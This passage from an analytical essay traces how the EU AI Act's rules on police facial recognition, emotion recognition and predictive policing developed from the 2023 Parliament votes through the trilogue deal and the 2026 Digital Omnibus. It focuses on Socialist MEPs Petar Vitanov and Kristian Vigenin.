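The Parliament's rule on recordings fell between the position of the Socialists, who had wanted to treat recordings exactly like live footage, and that of the Commission, which had wanted no special authorisation for searching them. Pingen (2023), in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, describes the Parliament's exception as limited to prosecuting serious crimes, and only after judicial authorisation. Police could ask a judge to let them search a railway station's recordings for a murderer, but not for someone who had dodged a fare.

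This exception departed from the Socialists' claim that timing makes little difference. It also addressed Fabienne Keller's 2021 objection, since police could again use facial recognition to find suspects after a terrorist attack. Whether a demonstrator was protected from a search of the footage a week later now depended on what counted as a serious crime and how closely judges examined each request.

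The Socialists got the word "location" into the committees' ban on predictive policing, but only to stop software from using a person's location, among other characteristics, to judge whether that person will offend. The ban still did not clearly cover a map that forecasts burglaries by street without assessing anyone who lives there.

Some specialists in law enforcement thought the Parliament had gone too far. *Remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in the context of law enforcement*, an article in the criminal law journal eucrim, criticised the Parliament's approach to the police as flawed. The absolute ban on live identification is most open to that criticism. If a child disappeared at a railway station, police could not have used the station's cameras to look for her face as people passed, even with a judge's permission.

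## From the June 2023 plenary vote to the law in force in 2026

The committees' text went to the full Parliament a month later. By then the EPP had tabled amendments to restore the Commission's three exceptions for live facial recognition, which it had failed to get through the committees. According to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*, this surprised other members because the EPP had already obtained an exception for court-approved searches of recordings.

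### The debate of 13 June 2023

Jeroen Lenaers, the Dutch EPP member who had also spoken in 2021, made his group's best case. According to the European Parliament's verbatim record, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), he said that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. A search of the previous day's recordings would come too late for them. His figure shows how much speed matters, but not how often a live camera would have found the child in time.

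Geoffroy Didier, from France, listed all three exceptions the EPP wanted, which would let police look for missing children, prevent terrorist acts and arrest people for offences carrying at least three years in prison. When a Green member challenged Didier's German colleague Andreas Schwab, Schwab mentioned only children and terrorism. Most of the other EPP speakers also mentioned only those two.

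Vitanov spoke for the Socialist group, after the committee speakers and Deirdre Clune of the EPP. He accused the EPP of watering down what the committees had agreed until the bans became meaningless. He then described a Pentagon project in which eight soldiers all got past an AI system designed to detect people. Some somersaulted for 300 metres, others used cardboard boxes, and one was disguised as a tree. The system had not been trained on data of people behaving like that. He concluded that "those who want to hide from AI systems will always find a way" and that the innocent would always suffer.

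The software in the story failed to detect a person at all, which is a different problem from failing to match a face to a photograph. The story still supports Vitanov's general point, because a robber who expects cameras can cover his face much more easily than he can somersault past them. Innocent people in the crowd will not cover theirs, so they will account for most of the false alerts. Vitanov's reply is therefore an argument against the exception for suspects, but it does not address Lenaers's example of a missing child, who is not trying to hide.

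In the rest of his speech, he repeated his 2021 arguments about bias and error, now citing data from campaign groups and LIBE's visit to Washington.

Benifei had opened the debate with a broader claim, that the cameras had no proven benefit for citizens' security, while the risks of abuse, discrimination and inaccuracy were proven, especially for women, children and people who are not white. No EPP speaker answered with a case in which live facial recognition had found a child or stopped an attack. Few EU police forces had used the technology, though, so the lack of proof was weak evidence, and Benifei cited no study himself. His answer in the closing speech also concerned suspects. He pointed out that police could still search recordings for people who had committed serious crimes, if a judge agreed.

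Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, had a better argument against the exceptions as a whole. He said judges have thousands of people on wanted lists at any time, so police would always have a reason to leave the cameras running. Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP objected that opponents kept bringing up China to end the discussion, when his group was talking about European states under the rule of law. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, had in effect already answered this when he asked Schwab about Russians whom police had identified by facial recognition and arrested for political reasons. He noted that those arrests also rested on criminal law.

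The Socialists were not entirely united. Mihai Tudose, a Romanian member of the group, wrote in a statement for the record that the text did not always strike the best balance between protecting human rights and using AI against crime and terrorism.

### The votes of 14 June

The Parliament kept the ban by 335 votes to 235, according to *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023). Members also rejected, by 327 votes to 233, an EPP recital stating that the benefits of live identification could outweigh its risks in extraordinary circumstances. They then adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* quotes Benifei as saying that a very large majority of the EPP had supported the report despite losing on biometrics.

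Benifei told reporters that the EPP's attempt had failed and that "it's better to respect pacts". Schwab had denied any breach during the debate, on the grounds that the EPP had asked for a separate vote on the same question in committee. Schwab was right about the live ban, which Benifei himself had said in May was not part of the compromise. Benifei's complaint is fairer if the exception for recordings was a concession made in return for the EPP's cooperation, as Agence Europe's account suggests.

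The S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, a press release issued that day, listed the ban on live facial recognition first among the group's achievements. But the ban still had to get through the trilogue, where both the governments and the Commission wanted exceptions. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reports that Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, favoured strict limits with room for cases such as terrorism and missing children.

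### What the Parliament gave up in December 2023

Negotiations began on the evening of the vote and ended on 8 December, after a final session that lasted more than 37 hours, according to Agence Europe. Police use of AI was among the last obstacles. Baccini (2023) reported in *22 hours not enough* on 7 December that negotiators had agreed in principle on the large models behind chatbots but not on which law enforcement practices to ban.

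The Parliament gave up its full ban on live biometric identification. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reports that the deal departed from the June position by permitting live use to find victims of abduction and trafficking, prevent terrorism and look for suspects in serious crimes. The final ban also covers only law enforcement, so the football club scanning faces at its gates is again subject only to data protection law on this point. The Parliament's ban on emotion recognition survived for workplaces and schools but not for police and border guards. AI lie detectors like the one in the iBorderCtrl project are therefore high-risk systems, as the Commission had proposed.

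The negotiators kept the committees' ban on building face databases from indiscriminately collected pictures. They also kept the ban on using biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, but exempted police who label or filter lawfully acquired data.

Benifei defended the deal as a whole rather than its rules on police. In the S&D Group's *S&Ds lead the way to world’s first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, he called it a great victory and talked about large AI models and the workplace. The text does not mention facial recognition, which was the first item in the June release. When the Parliament voted on the final text in March 2024, he said that the Socialists had defended fundamental rights in every round "without making any concessions". By then they had conceded the ban on facial recognition, though perhaps not the principle behind it.

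The campaign group AlgorithmWatch acknowledged that the Parliament had added key safeguards, but accused governments of choosing to "leave people without protection in situations where they would need it most". Digital rights groups also objected that developers would have a say in whether their own systems counted as high-risk. This matters for policing too, because most of the Act's duties for police software depend on that classification.

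Vitanov probably had some part in these negotiations, but its extent is unclear. Under the Parliament's rules, its negotiating team includes the shadow rapporteur of every group that wants to take part. But the Parliament named only Benifei and Tudorache as lead members when it announced the deal, and the Socialist group quoted only Benifei. Vitanov later spoke of "immense pressure" from industry, lobbyists and some member states in the Council. This is consistent with his having taken part, but a colleague who followed the talks from outside could have said the same.

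### The vote of March 2024

The Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu, a website that compiles the Parliament's voting records, 129 Socialists voted in favour, none voted against, one abstained and ten did not vote. The EPP supported the text almost unanimously. The Left had opposed the exceptions alongside the Socialists, and 21 of its 29 voting members voted against the text.

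Vitanov almost certainly voted in favour. The group totals rule out a vote against, though they do not identify him, and BTA's *Bulgarian MEPs Comment on Upcoming EU AI Legislation* reports that he called the law "a great victory" when speaking to Bulgarian journalists in Strasbourg. It also reports that he confirmed the law would ban real-time biometric identification. That statement omits the exceptions he had argued against nine months earlier, but BTA was paraphrasing and may have shortened his answer.

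In the S&D Group's press release *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality, thanks to S&Ds*, Vitanov said the Socialists should be proud that they had safeguarded people's fundamental rights, and Benifei said that AI would not be able to predict whether someone might commit a crime. Both men overstated the law's protections.

### The final rules on police use

The AI Act is Regulation 2024/1689. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy that includes this year's changes.

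Article 5 prohibits police from using live remote identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of crime, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years for it

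These exceptions resemble those the Commission proposed in 2021. The exception for missing people is wider because it now includes adults. The exception for suspects is narrower. Its list of crimes is half as long and no longer includes swindling or the forgery of administrative documents, and the sentence threshold has risen from three years to four.

Police may use a live system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They need a national law that permits the use, an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, and limits on time, place and persons. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If they do not get it, they must stop and delete the data and results. They must also report each use to the national data protection and market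 surveillance authorities.

These conditions partly address Breyer's objection. A long list of wanted people does not by itself justify leaving the cameras on, because every use needs a specific target and a time limit. How well the conditions work depends largely on how readily judges renew their permission.

The Act classifies searches of recordings as high-risk rather than prohibiting them. When police look for a particular suspect or convicted person, Article 26 requires them to get authorisation from a court or administrative authority within 48 hours. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. These limits are stricter than those the Commission proposed, but they omit the Parliament's restriction to serious crimes, so any criminal offence can qualify. In a country where fare dodging is a crime, the Act would not stop police from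 asking to search a station's recordings for a passenger who hadn't paid, although data protection law might.

Police also need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect, provided they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption matters because identifying unknown people is one of the main reasons to use the software.

The Act prohibits assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" makes this ban much narrower than the one Parliament adopted. A predictive policing program that combines a profile with other evidence may be legal as a high-risk system. Police can also use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective facts linked to the crime. Maps that predict burglaries,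 which the Socialists wanted to ban in 2022, remain legal.

### An armed robbery under four versions of the rules

Suppose a man robs a jeweller's at gunpoint and escapes. Police have a picture of his face from the shop's camera and think he will try to leave the city by train. They want to run facial recognition on the station's live cameras and, if he does not appear, search the station's recordings the next day.

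| Version | Live cameras | Recordings the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Allowed with a national law and approval from a court or independent authority, if the maximum sentence is at least three years | Allowed under the high-risk rules, without special authorisation |
| Socialist amendments, June 2022 | Banned | Banned |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Banned | Allowed for a serious crime, with a judge's authorisation |
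| AI Act, 2024 | Allowed with a national law and approval from a court or independent authority, if the maximum sentence is at least four years | Allowed with authorisation, except for the initial identification of a suspect |

Armed robbery was on the Commission's list of crimes and is on the shorter list in the Act. It generally carries a sentence of well over four years, so the sentence threshold is unlikely to make a difference. For this suspect, the law is close to the proposal Vitanov and the Socialists set out to change. The police can still scan every passenger's face, though they have more paperwork and a fixed deadline for emergency requests.

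The Socialists had more lasting influence on the rules for the next day's investigation. Once police have a name for the robber, they need authorisation to search the recordings for him, which the Commission would not have required. If they first run the shop's picture through a database to identify him, the exemption for initial identification probably applies.

### The bans in application since February 2025

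The prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. Police can use live facial recognition under the exceptions only if their country has first passed a national law allowing it, and that law can be stricter than the Act. Governments also decide how far their public authorities can be fined, so a police force that breaks the ban may not have to pay a fine.

Two days after the bans took effect, the Commission published guidelines on how to interpret them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the law means. They cover the "significant delay" that separates live from later identification, which the Commission had left undefined in 2021. The Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person is likely to have left the place where the camera recorded them. Police who waited a few minutes while the robber stood on the platform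 could therefore not claim to be searching a recording.

The Commission also considers that the ban on predictive policing does not in principle cover forecasts about places, because they do not assess a specific individual. This reading confirms the gap that Benifei and the Socialists in LIBE had tried to close. The ban may still apply to a program that uses a neighbourhood's score to judge a particular resident.

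### The 2026 omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act as part of a larger package, before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

Its main effect on policing is to delay the high-risk rules for police systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The reasons given are that technical standards were late and that governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. The bans in Article 5 stay in force, but the delay includes Article 26, which requires authorisation for searches of recordings. Until December 2027, the Act adds no authorisation requirement for police who search the station's footage, and they remain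 subject only to other EU and national law on police data. The authorisation requirement was the most important safeguard on facial recognition that the Parliament had added to the Commission's proposal.

Older systems may have even longer to comply. A company that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The 2024 Act gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply, and gave AI components of the EU's large border and police databases, some of which Vitanov had dealt with in LIBE, until the end of 2030.

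Some of the changes relate to earlier criticisms. Users of high-risk systems, including police forces, may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. This could help find the discriminatory errors Vitanov had complained about, but it also means handling more of the data he wanted to protect. Developers who decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk must still register it, but can provide less information. The Commission has meanwhile published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk (Paul, Weiss, *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

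The omnibus also added two bans to Article 5, on AI that makes intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Authorities can still generate abuse material where national law allows it for criminal investigations.

### Kristian Vigenin and Petar Vitanov

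Kristian Vigenin, also a Bulgarian Socialist, took the role on the omnibus that Vitanov had held on the original Act. Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* lists him as the group's shadow rapporteur in LIBE and Benifei as its shadow in IMCO. This time the Socialists had no rapporteur on the AI file. Michael McNamara of Renew led for LIBE and Arba Kokalari of the EPP for IMCO. In the 2023 debate, Kokalari had urged members to let police use live AI to stop terrorist attacks and kidnappings.

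While Vitanov had worked on a proposal the Socialists wanted to make stricter, Vigenin was mostly trying to stop an existing law from becoming weaker. Fakti.bg quotes him telling the plenary that the group had protected the Act's main achievements, banned systems that create intimate images without consent, and kept companies' obligation to invest in training their staff. He added that the group had not allowed simplification to weaken the rules on transparency, supervision and fundamental rights.

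The claim about training is only partly right. In December 2023 the Socialists listed among their successes a duty to *ensure* that staff know enough about AI, but under the omnibus companies need only take measures to *support* the development of that knowledge. Vigenin also did not mention in these remarks that police would have 16 more months before the high-risk rules applied to them.

Vitanov and Vigenin both made citizens' rights central to their case and regarded the result as a success for their group. But Vitanov had put fundamental rights ahead of technological progress and even security, while Vigenin argued for a European model that combines rights with competitiveness. Vigenin spoke about personal data, dependence on foreign technology and data centres' water use, but not about facial recognition or police use of AI, on which Vitanov had spent most of his effort. This does not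 show that Vigenin disagreed with Vitanov. The omnibus did not reopen the exceptions for live identification, so he had less reason to discuss them.
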